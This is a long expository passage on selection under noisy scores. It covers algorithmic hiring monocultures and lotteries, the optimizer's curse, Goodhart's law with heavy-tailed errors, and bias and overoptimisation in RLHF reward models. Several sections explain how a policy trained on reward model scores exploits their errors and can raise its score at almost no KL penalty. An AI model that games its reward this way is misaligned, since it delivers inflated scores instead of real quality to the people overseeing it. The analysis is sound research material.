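To settle the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest of the 78 risk scores. In effect, the prison labels someone high risk only if every model does. They defend this with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the average of the simple models they started from, the rule lowered the false positive rate from 43% to 28% and raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. The average of the two error rates fell slightly.

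The rule mostly trades fewer false positives for more false negatives, so whether it is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. About 29% of the people released in 2019 reoffended. At that rate, the rule avoids about 11 false positives and adds about four false negatives for every 100 people. It is the better choice if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high risk. Some officials would put the ratio higher.

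The rule flags only people whom all 78 models rate as high risk. The 28% of non-reoffenders it flagged would therefore have been wrongly labeled high risk whichever model the prison had chosen.

### Arbitrary errors and repeated exclusion

Should the person whom one model rejects and another accepts have a complaint? Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on a philosophical argument that the answer depends on how many decision-makers repeat the error. Applied to private employers, the argument has four premises:

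1. A hiring rule is arbitrary if it serves the employer's own aims badly, for example by rejecting people because of a meaningless pattern in old data.
2. An employer owes applicants no general duty to pursue its own aims efficiently. A single arbitrary rejection therefore does not wrong the applicant, unless the employer also discriminates, breaks a promise or violates some other right.
3. If many employers use the same software, or software trained on similar data, they can all reject the same person for the same meaningless reason.
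4. Shutting a person out of a large share of jobs does serious harm, and serious harm needs a justification. A rule that doesn't even serve the employers cannot supply one.

The wrong therefore lies in applying the same rule repeatedly, not in the rule's arbitrariness. An accurate rule would be easier to defend, but even accuracy might not justify a rule that left someone with almost nowhere to apply. So the remedy is to make decisions less uniform.

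The second premise is the easiest to dispute, and it is plainly false for public agencies. A household that qualifies for a benefit has a legal right to it, so even one refusal wrongs the household. The premise is more plausible for private employers, but it makes responsibility hard to assign. If no employer does wrong by rejecting the applicant, none seems obliged to stop. A vendor that supplies all of them, or a regulator, is better placed to act.

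The pymetrics data give some support to the third premise. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the decisions had been independent and each had followed the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated how often independent decisions would produce total rejection given each position's own rejection rate, and the actual rate was higher for every number of applications.

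One cause is that some employers used exactly the same model, so a second application got the same score. Another is that the vendor stored each applicant's results and reused them for up to 330 days. Someone who played the games badly once, perhaps because they were tired, could have that result used in every application for most of a year. A random error becomes systematic when every employer relies on it.

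However, rejections that cluster on the same people are not necessarily mistakes. Some applicants are less suitable for most jobs, and twenty careful human recruiters would also tend to reject the same ones. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Rejection by every firm an applicant applied to was about as common as independent decisions would predict. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removes the main legitimate reason for rejections to cluster. The contrast with this experiment therefore probably overstates how much of the clustering comes from shared software.

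Applicants could also, in principle, avoid being rejected everywhere. The researchers ran 939 of them through 495 models, and each got a recommendation from at least 52. In practice, people apply to a limited range of jobs. If they chose among positions that attracted similar applicants, they would have needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

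Hiring with language models raises the same concern, because different models make many of the same errors. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of total exclusion across groups. Human employers discriminate too, but some do so much more than others, so an applicant treated unfairly by one has a better chance elsewhere. Applicants lose that chance when every employer shares the same bias, even a modest one.

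### Lotteries and like cases

If repetition is the problem, one solution is to let chance vary the outcome. Suppose ten employers each have 100 interview places, and the same 200 people, all about equally qualified, apply to every one. If the employers all use the same model, 100 people get ten interviews each and the others get none. If each employer draws lots, everyone gets five interviews on average, and the chance of getting none is about one in 1,000. There are 1,000 rejections either way, but they no longer fall on the same people. The draws have to be separate, because a single lottery for all ten employers would again leave 100 people with no interviews.

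Jain and colleagues base their case for lotteries on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. When several people have a claim to something scarce, such as a kidney, giving it to the person with the strongest claim overrides the other claims. A lottery at least gives each claimant a chance, and weighting it gives those with stronger claims a better chance. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving a transplant and another has 49%, Broome would find it implausible that the second should have no chance of getting the kidney.

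Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objected that it would be very unfair for someone with a trivial claim to win such a lottery against someone with an overwhelming one. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest candidates get half the places directly and only those near the cut-off draw lots for the rest. In one set of simulations, when there were more than two decision-makers, accepting a 2% loss in the usefulness of the choices reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%.

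They also tested lotteries on records of about 78,000 unemployed people in Switzerland, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When they picked the quarter with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of the choices were right. A partial lottery near the cut-off reduced this by only 0.8%. In another version, they trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone whom all 11 selected, and held a lottery for the remaining places, weighted by how many models had selected each person. With one type of model, 64.1% of these choices were right, compared with 64.3% without a lottery. Accuracy falls only slightly because the lottery mostly reshuffles people whom the models cannot reliably distinguish.

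When places are scarce, no method can give equally strong candidates the same result, but a lottery gives them the same chance. An obvious objection is that it treats like cases differently, since two people with identical files can get different results. But a fixed ranking also decides between two candidates by luck if retraining the model would swap them, even though it may look more consistent. That single decision then applies at every employer that uses the ranking.

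Lotteries have more serious limits. The version with 11 models gives no chance to anyone whom no model selects, just as choosing among the 78 Catalan models at random would not have helped the people all of them flagged. A weighted lottery also reproduces any bias in its weights, so if the scores understate one group's claims, its members will get too small a chance.

The complaint that like cases are treated differently is much stronger where nothing is scarce. Every household that qualifies for a benefit should get it, and refusing some at random would only distribute the injustice among them. Jain and colleagues themselves rule out lotteries in criminal justice, because a court has to judge each defendant on the facts of the case and not in competition with others. Patients don't compete for a correct diagnosis either. If models' predictions for a patient differ, the doctor needs to know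 that, and drawing lots between the models would hide it.

In such cases, an institution can instead decide in advance which way to resolve doubt. Under Singh and Castillo's rule, two prisoners with identical records always get the same score, which no lottery could guarantee, and neither suffers because the prison happened to pick a harsher model. But the public bears more of the remaining errors, when prisoners labelled low risk reoffend.

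## Choosing the highest score: how unbiased noise becomes overestimation

Giving a place to the highest scorer involves luck, as a lottery does by design, because a high score partly reflects a favourable error. Anyone who picks the top score will therefore tend to overrate what they picked, even if the scores are right on average.

Suppose the benefit agency has one emergency grant and uses system A or B to estimate which of 100 households needs it most. If all 100 are equally needy, A's highest estimate will be about $100 too high on average. B's will be only about $5 too high, because its usual underestimate of $20 offsets most of the overestimation that comes from picking the highest estimate.

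### Why the winner's score is too high

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this disappointment comes from the selection itself and not from any bias in the estimates. Take 100 equally good options and score each with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Any one score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest score is too low only if all 100 are, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. More generally, the highest score is below x only if every score is, so

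P(highest score < x) = Φ(x)¹⁰⁰,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. This reaches one half at about 2.46, and the average highest score is about 2.51. Since every option is truly worth zero, the winner's score is too high by that amount. The figure is 0.85 for three options and 3.24 for 1,000, and it grows in proportion to the noise.

The problem shrinks when the options clearly differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their original figures, simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and noise with a standard deviation of 1. With gaps of 1 between the values, the highest-scoring option's score was too high by 0.54 on average, and that option was the best one 73% of the time. With gaps of 3, its score was too high by only 0.07 on average, and it was the best option 98% of the time.

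If the options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agency picks, but trusting the highest score can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the agency could keep an existing option that it knows to be worth 1 more than each of the 100. The highest of the 100 scores will almost certainly exceed that option's value, so an agency that takes scores at face value will switch to something worse. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a similar example with ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. If nine have noisy estimates and one knows the true value, the well-informed bidder wins only when the other nine all guess low, about one time in 500.

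### Correcting the winner's score

The remedy is to pull each score towards the average, by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. Let the true values v be normal with mean μ and variance τ², and let each score be s = v + e, where e is independent normal noise with mean zero and variance σ². Suppose we predict v by keeping a fraction k of the score's distance from the mean. The prediction is then off by

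(v − μ) − k(s − μ).

The covariance of this remainder with the score is τ² − k(τ² + σ²), which is zero when k = τ²/(τ² + σ²). When normal variables like these have zero covariance, they are independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. Therefore

expected true value = μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (s − μ).

The formula applies to the winner as it does to any other option, because once we know an option's score, we learn nothing more about its error from the fact that it beat the others.

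Now suppose the households' needs vary, with a standard deviation of $20. The formula keeps 20% of a score's distance from the mean for A and 80% for B. A's highest score will typically be $112 above average, but that household will need only about $22 more than average. B's highest score, after adding back the $20 bias, will typically be $56 above average, and that household will need about $45 more than average. A perfect system would select a household that needs about $50 more. B therefore selects a much needier household than A does, and would do so even if nobody knew about its bias.

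If every score is equally noisy, the correction changes the winner's expected value but not which option wins. If some scores are noisier than others, it can also change which option wins. Suppose A estimates one household's need at $60 above average, and the corrected B estimates another's at $30 above. Their expected needs are $12 and $24 above average, so the second household should get the grant. Without the correction, the noisiest candidates win too often. Arbuzov cites a finding that six of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, about four times their share, because small schools' average scores fluctuate more.

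The correction requires knowing the average true value, how much true values vary, and how noisy the scores are. If the agency believed that needs had a standard deviation of $40 instead of $20, it would keep half of A's score and expect the winner to need $56 more than average, when the real figure is $22. The agency could estimate τ² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores, but this works only if it has measured all the noise.

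Hu and Tang (2026) tested this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* with language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. Each round produced four rewrites, and they used 600 other questions to estimate each one's true performance. With 16 test questions, the highest-scoring rewrite's real advantage over its round's average was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. In one set of runs, shrinking the measured advantages cut their average error from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6.

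The shrinkage correction was less reliable when a system reused the same questions in every round. In the main experiment, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Across many runs with 16 questions, shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement of the gains, but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points for particular model and task combinations. It cannot remove an error that all the rewrites in a round share, such as a lucky score for the version they are trying to beat. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

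An inflated score need not mean a poor choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that selecting the best option is enough to avoid regret, however wrong its estimate is. Hu and Tang found an example in GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions. On one task, GEPA's score with 16 validation questions rose by 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2. With 256 questions the score was far more accurate, but the real gain was still about 19 points, partly because the longer test left time for fewer candidates. But with MIPROv2, a program that compares largely the same candidates whatever the test's length, using 256 questions instead of 16 raised the real gain from 5.8 points to 11.4.

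### Biases that leave the ranking alone and biases that decide it

B's bias did not affect its choice because subtracting $20 from every estimate leaves the order unchanged. (It would matter if the agency instead gave a grant to every household above a fixed level of need.) A much smaller bias can do more damage if it favours one kind of candidate.

Suppose 50 of the households are tenants, 50 are homeowners, and the only difference between them is that each homeowner needs $3 a month more than each tenant. B's highest estimate goes to a homeowner about 68% of the time. System C has the same $10 noise as B, but overestimates tenants' needs by $4 and underestimates homeowners' by $4. With C, tenants appear to need $5 more than homeowners, and one of them gets the grant about 78% of the time. C's errors are symmetric around zero and its mean squared error is 116, compared with 500 for B. C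 is better than B on both criteria, but it usually picks a household from the less needy group.

This kind of bias has a larger effect when selection is stronger. With noise of $10, a $5 advantage makes a score at least $25 above average 3.7 times as likely, and a score at least $45 above average more than nine times as likely. The winning score rises with the number of candidates, so a small advantage matters more when there are many.

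Adding judges may do little to correct a ranking, because averaging does not remove errors that the judges share. Arbuzov considers language models used as judges to rank 20 other models that are equally good. Each judge's scores include random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a taste for particular models' styles with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single judge overrates the winner by 2.09 on average. Averaging ten judges reduces this to 0.66 if their tastes are unrelated, but only to 1.07 if their tastes have a correlation of 0.9.

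### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is closely related to *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical patterns that break down when policymakers try to use them for control. Its popular version says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

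- In the *regressional* form, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise.
- In the *extremal* form, selection reaches extreme cases where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before.
- In the *causal* form, someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades.
- In the *adversarial* form, other people with different goals exploit the measure.

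They model the regressional form as above, with a measure equal to the goal plus normal noise. They say it cannot be avoided, since any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at the extremes. But the shrinkage formula shows that the effect can be mild. If the noise is normal and 20% of a score's distance from the mean is real value, an option that scores $100 higher is still worth $20 more on average, so higher scores are worth pursuing even though they are overestimates.

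Extremal failures can be much worse, even when a model has a good record. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model of treatment effects that uses data from randomly assigned treatments and is accurate, stable and calibrated overall. The model still picks a treatment that has none of the predicted benefit. Its errors are large only where data are sparse, so they hardly affect its average accuracy, but a search for the highest predicted benefit selects one of those errors.

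### Light and heavy tails

Even independent noise can make strong selection useless if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes errors by their *tails*, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. For *heavy-tailed* errors, this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Normally distributed errors are *light-tailed*.

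Suppose the true values of options are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we accept only options that score at least 10. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to be accepted, while an option with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. If errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the better option is about 15,000 times as likely to be accepted. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, a common kind of heavy tail, the better option is only (10/9)³ ≈ 1.37 times as likely to be accepted.

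For a cut-off t and this cubic tail, an option worth v is about 1 + 3v/t times as likely to get in as one worth nothing. Averaging v with these weights gives 3/t, because v has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A higher cut-off therefore lowers the average true value of the accepted options:

| Cut-off score | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with cubic-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
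| 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

The heavy-tailed errors could be symmetric around zero. Dividing them by ten would make them much smaller on average than the normal errors and make scores this high rarer, but it would leave the last column essentially unchanged. At a mild cut-off, the smaller errors would still be preferable. So which of two scoring systems is better can depend on how strictly someone plans to select.

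Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the cut-off eventually brings the average true value of the accepted options back to that of a randomly picked option. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit. Exponential errors fall between these cases. For example, with an exponential error that averages 1 and the normal true values used here, the gain levels off at 1.

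El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe the heavy-tailed case as a negative correlation between score and goal among the top scores. This is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' result, because the average true value in the table falls as the cut-off rises but never drops below the population average of zero. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on these results, uses "catastrophic" to mean losing all the gain from selection, not ending up worse than before, as explained in a discussion of the post.

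Developers who train a model on scores usually shift it towards high-scoring outputs rather than applying a cut-off, and penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The usual penalty, *KL divergence*, measures how much the probabilities of its outputs have changed. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can raise its average score a great deal with almost no penalty. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and incurs a penalty of about 0.15. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but the penalty is only about 0.0003. Almost all the model's outputs stay the same, so their true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but whether training finds them depends on how the training proceeds.

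### When errors depend on true value

Both results about cut-offs assume that the errors are independent of true value. So does a similar guarantee that, when errors are light-tailed, training with a weak enough penalty yields unlimited true value. The proof that a model can get high scores with almost no penalty doesn't need this assumption.

Errors that average zero at every true value are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values are normal with standard deviation 1. The score is exact for options worth less than −1 or more than 1, but has normal noise of standard deviation 2 for those in between. At high cut-offs, nearly all the accepted options come from the noisy middle group, because exact scores that high are much rarer. The average true value therefore cannot keep growing. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as zero, but the noise still favours the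 better options within the middle group, so the limit is 1.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to normal values and errors that are correlated. If the true values have variance a, the errors have variance b and their covariance is c, the average true value at a high cut-off t is about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × t.

With c = 0, the fraction is the shrinkage factor. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the average keeps rising if true values vary more than errors do. They still count this as a "benign" form of Goodhart's law, because the correlation between score and value among the accepted options falls to zero. They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors mostly belong to options of little value, so stronger selection drives the true value towards its minimum.

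Selection can also do harm when errors are normal, if they vary more than the true values. Suppose the variances are 1 for true values and 4 for errors, and the covariance is −1.5, so that worse options tend to have more flattering errors. The fraction is then −0.25, and an option that scores 4 above average is expected to be worth 1 less than average. Reward models score another model's outputs during training. Kwa and colleagues suspect some similar dependence in these models, because optimizing hard for their scores can lower quality even though the two tested appeared light-tailed.

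Nobody could detect this problem from the symmetry of these errors or their average size. If errors with the same distribution were independent of true value, the option that scores 4 above average would be worth 0.8 more than average instead of 1 less. Before selecting on a score, people therefore need to know which options tend to get scores that are too high, and how large the rarest errors can be.

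## Learned reward models: noisy human labels and consistent biases

The labels a reward model learns from largely determine which outputs it overrates. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), labellers pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores then train the policy, the language model that writes the responses. Labellers make random mistakes and also share tastes, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, and these two kinds of error affect the scores very differently.

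### From pairwise choices to scores

Most developers fit reward models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. It gives each response a score r, and the chance that a labeller prefers response 1 to response 2 is

P = exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The predicted chance that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that labellers typically compare each response only once. The reward model therefore has to infer its scores from features that many responses share.

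Suppose a fraction ε of the labels flip at random, whatever the responses. The chance that the label favours response 1 becomes

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

In a Bradley-Terry reward model, a response that scores 2 points higher than another is preferred in 88% of comparisons. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, that rate falls to 73%, and the fitted lead shrinks from 2 to about 1. A lead of 4 shrinks to 1.3. The better response still gets the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

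Flips also make each label less informative. For closely matched responses, getting the same precision at a flip rate of ε takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 3 times as many at 20%, 11 at 35% and 100 at 45%. This fits the results of *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), where training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but an increase of 10 percentage points in the noise rate could lower its win rate by 30 points.

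Real labellers probably make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, as Sun and colleagues assume. These extra mistakes do not change the order either, as long as labellers are right more than half the time on every kind of pair.

A preference that labellers share can change which response the reward model ranks higher. Suppose every labeller unknowingly adds half a point for each extra 100 words. A response that is 1 point worse but 300 words longer then leads by 0.5 and wins about 62% of comparisons. The reward model learns to score it higher, and more labels only make the estimate of the length bonus more precise. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) looked for such bonuses by regressing reward models' scores on features of the text. The features that developers wanted to reward had significant effects, but the scores were also notably sensitive to unwanted features.

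### Human and AI labellers

Developers increasingly use AI models as labellers because they are much cheaper than people. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a rule of thumb for choosing between them: human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias.

The closest primary evidence for the claim about noise is *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which compared crowdworkers with AI labellers. A single human label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4 with a fixed prompt. The best GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority 68% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

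This comparison cannot show that people are less biased. It uses the human majority as the right answer, so any bias that most crowdworkers share counts as correct. One such bias was a preference for longer responses, which the AI labellers shared. The crowdworkers rated a small model trained on human feedback above ChatGPT, probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its responses under 1,000 characters.

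The same experiment also trained models on the labels, and human judges compared each model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The model trained on human labels won 55% of the time, the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and one trained on deliberately noisy AI labels won 43%, slightly below the 44% it scored before this training. Among AI labels, consistency helped. Human labels did best, but that may partly be because the labellers and judges had similar tastes.

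Human inconsistency can also be asymmetric. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which people rated the same or similar items more than once. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

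The less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, which would not happen if such errors were symmetric. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Adding more raters in the same mix would not have removed this difference.

The changed verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the pattern. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters produces better reward models.

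*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured bias and noise separately. People and language models estimated what share of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. The right answer came from at least 50 members of each group, who had rated every comment for themselves. A single estimate from a GPT model was much less noisy than one person's estimate, as the rule of thumb predicts, but it was also less biased. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would find a comment toxic.

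One model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings from group members. The average of enough direct ratings must be more accurate than the model's estimate, because that average defines the right answer. Estimating a group's opinion is also a different task from choosing the better of two responses.

Other evidence fits the rule better. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), on automated essay scoring, cites one study in which a model gave lower scores than human raters on average and another that found noticeable model bias. It also notes that human judgments are biased. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement rates for preference labels in two categories. AI labellers working alone reached 75% and 63%, and people without AI tools reached 81% and 76%. When people guided the AI labellers and the system retrieved relevant examples for them,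 agreement reached 93% and 84%.

The claim that AI labels are more consistent has therefore held up well, while the claim that human labels are less biased depends on the task and on who defines the right answer. The second claim is easiest to defend when the aim is to match what people prefer, and hardest when people prefer something they would reject on reflection, such as a confident falsehood. Developers have not settled the question. Lambert notes that AI preference data performs about as well as human data in academic work, yet leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

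### Measured biases in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models near the top of a standard ranking and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

| Bias | What the tests found | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long answers; several newer ones penalized them, even when they were correct | Much smaller |
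| Overconfidence | All five preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge | Smaller in all five |
| Answer order | Preferences varied by 2–28% with the position of the answer | Smaller in three |
| Sycophancy | When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24–63% of the time | No improvement without a cost elsewhere |
| Style | Scores had weak correlations, about 0.1 on average, with resemblance to particular language models | Resistant to a simple correction |

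The length results show that trying to remove one bias can create the opposite one. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to stop them from rewarding long answers. Fein and colleagues gave the models mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 180 words and a correct answer of either about 170 or about 480 words. Some newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was the longer version.

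Hedging a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy on such scores encourages it to sound certain whether or not it is right, much as a test with no penalty for wrong answers does. The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain its errors on that test.

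The correction works on a reward model's *activations*, the list of numbers h from which it computes a score. To find the direction that represents hedging, for example, the researchers collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer with and without a hedge. They averaged the activations for each version, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, they replaced h with

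h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p and leaves the rest unchanged.

In the older model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Applying the length, order and overconfidence corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In one test, the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. The length correction removed nearly all the remaining correlation between length and score, but it raised the share of correct picks only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

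The method failed on sycophancy because agreeing with the user is often right. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced the scores of answers that agreed with a correct suggestion. A bias that always adds points for the same superficial feature is much easier to remove than one that is mixed with a useful signal.

### Overoptimisation and ensembles

A policy trained on biased scores produces more of whatever the bias rewards. In *AlpacaFarm*, choosing the best of 16 responses by reward model score raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. With further training, the scores can keep rising while the quality of the responses falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020 with models that summarised text. As the policy moved further from its starting point, human ratings rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

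Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the pattern by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. When they picked the best of n responses, the true gain followed

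d(α − βd),

where α reflects the initial rate of improvement and β how quickly the smaller model misleads. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 and is back to zero when d = 4. For reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more labels generally reduced the problem.

This experiment treated the large model's choices as the truth, so all the overoptimisation came from the smaller models' failure to learn those choices. A better reward model corrects that failure, but it doesn't correct any difference between what labellers choose and what is good, and it may reproduce their biases more faithfully.

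In *AlpacaFarm*, policies trained on human labels or noisy AI labels showed overoptimisation, but policies trained on GPT-4's consistent labels did not. The proposed explanation is that noisy labels leave random errors in the reward model, which the policy then exploits. That is plausible when the number of labels is limited. But GPT-4 was also the judge, so the test could not detect a loss of quality caused by GPT-4's biases. GPT-4 rated picking the best of 1,024 responses well above reinforcement learning, whereas reinforcement learning scored higher in the experiment with human labels and human judges.

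Another remedy is to combine several reward models in an ensemble. As with panels of judges, averaging their scores reduces the errors peculiar to each model but not the ones they share. Using the lowest score instead of the average gives extra protection where the models disagree, but it doesn't help against a shared bias, which causes no disagreement.

Eisenstein and colleagues found this pattern in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, because their members shared some errors and the policies exploited those. The reduction was larger when the members came from separate pretraining runs and not just separate fine-tuning runs. The results of Fein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of their five reward models might partly cancel the length biases, which point in different directions, but would probably keep the overconfidence and sycophancy,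 which all five have.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Only the order of the scores matters when picking the best of several responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to preserve only the true order, not the exact distances between scores. In reinforcement learning, however, those distances affect how quickly the policy improves.

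Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the answers perfectly. In the simplest kind of policy, with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, training pushes an answer's parameter up at the rate

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

For the good answer, this is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 with the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with the second, a hundred times as much.

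In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the spread of scores across a policy's outputs *reward variance*. They prove that when reward variance is low, both the score and the true reward rise slowly, however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying every score by 100 would fix the example above, so they put all their reward models on a common scale. Variance is still low when a reward model clearly separates responses that the policy rarely gives but hardly distinguishes the common ones. The best reward model for one policy may therefore be a poor one for another.

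Reward variance is not the same as noise. If each score is the response's true value plus an independent error, then

reward variance = variance of true values + variance of errors.

Either part can speed up training, but only the first speeds up improvement in the true reward. In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, training with the reward model that had the highest reward variance raised that model's own scores the most, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate.

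In another experiment, they compressed the scores of the ground-truth reward without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, yet it improved the policy more slowly than models with 59–66% accuracy on the policy's own responses. After one pass through the training data, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of reward variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the compressed one. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, where the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell.

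*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same training rule to sort reward errors by their effects. An error usually does no harm if the response still scores below the policy's average, because training then makes that response less likely. An error on a very improbable response also has little effect, because the size of the update is proportional to the response's probability.

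Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and many poor ones share the remaining probability and each have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training pushes the policy towards a response in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This push is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best response and 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one, so the policy shifts towards the mediocre response and the best one at first becomes even rarer. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the push towards it disappears and the best response gains ground. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this error saves can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough to begin with.

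The same effect makes partial credit risky. They trained a small model to satisfy two writing constraints, one much easier than the other. Giving half marks for each sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it satisfied both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy at the start, both schemes tended to work.

Shang and colleagues also tried to improve the usual accuracy measure by ignoring mistakes on responses that score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models, the revised measure generally predicted training results better, but its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers therefore can't rely on either the number of ranking mistakes or this simple adjustment for harm to choose a reward model.

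### The dispute over label noise

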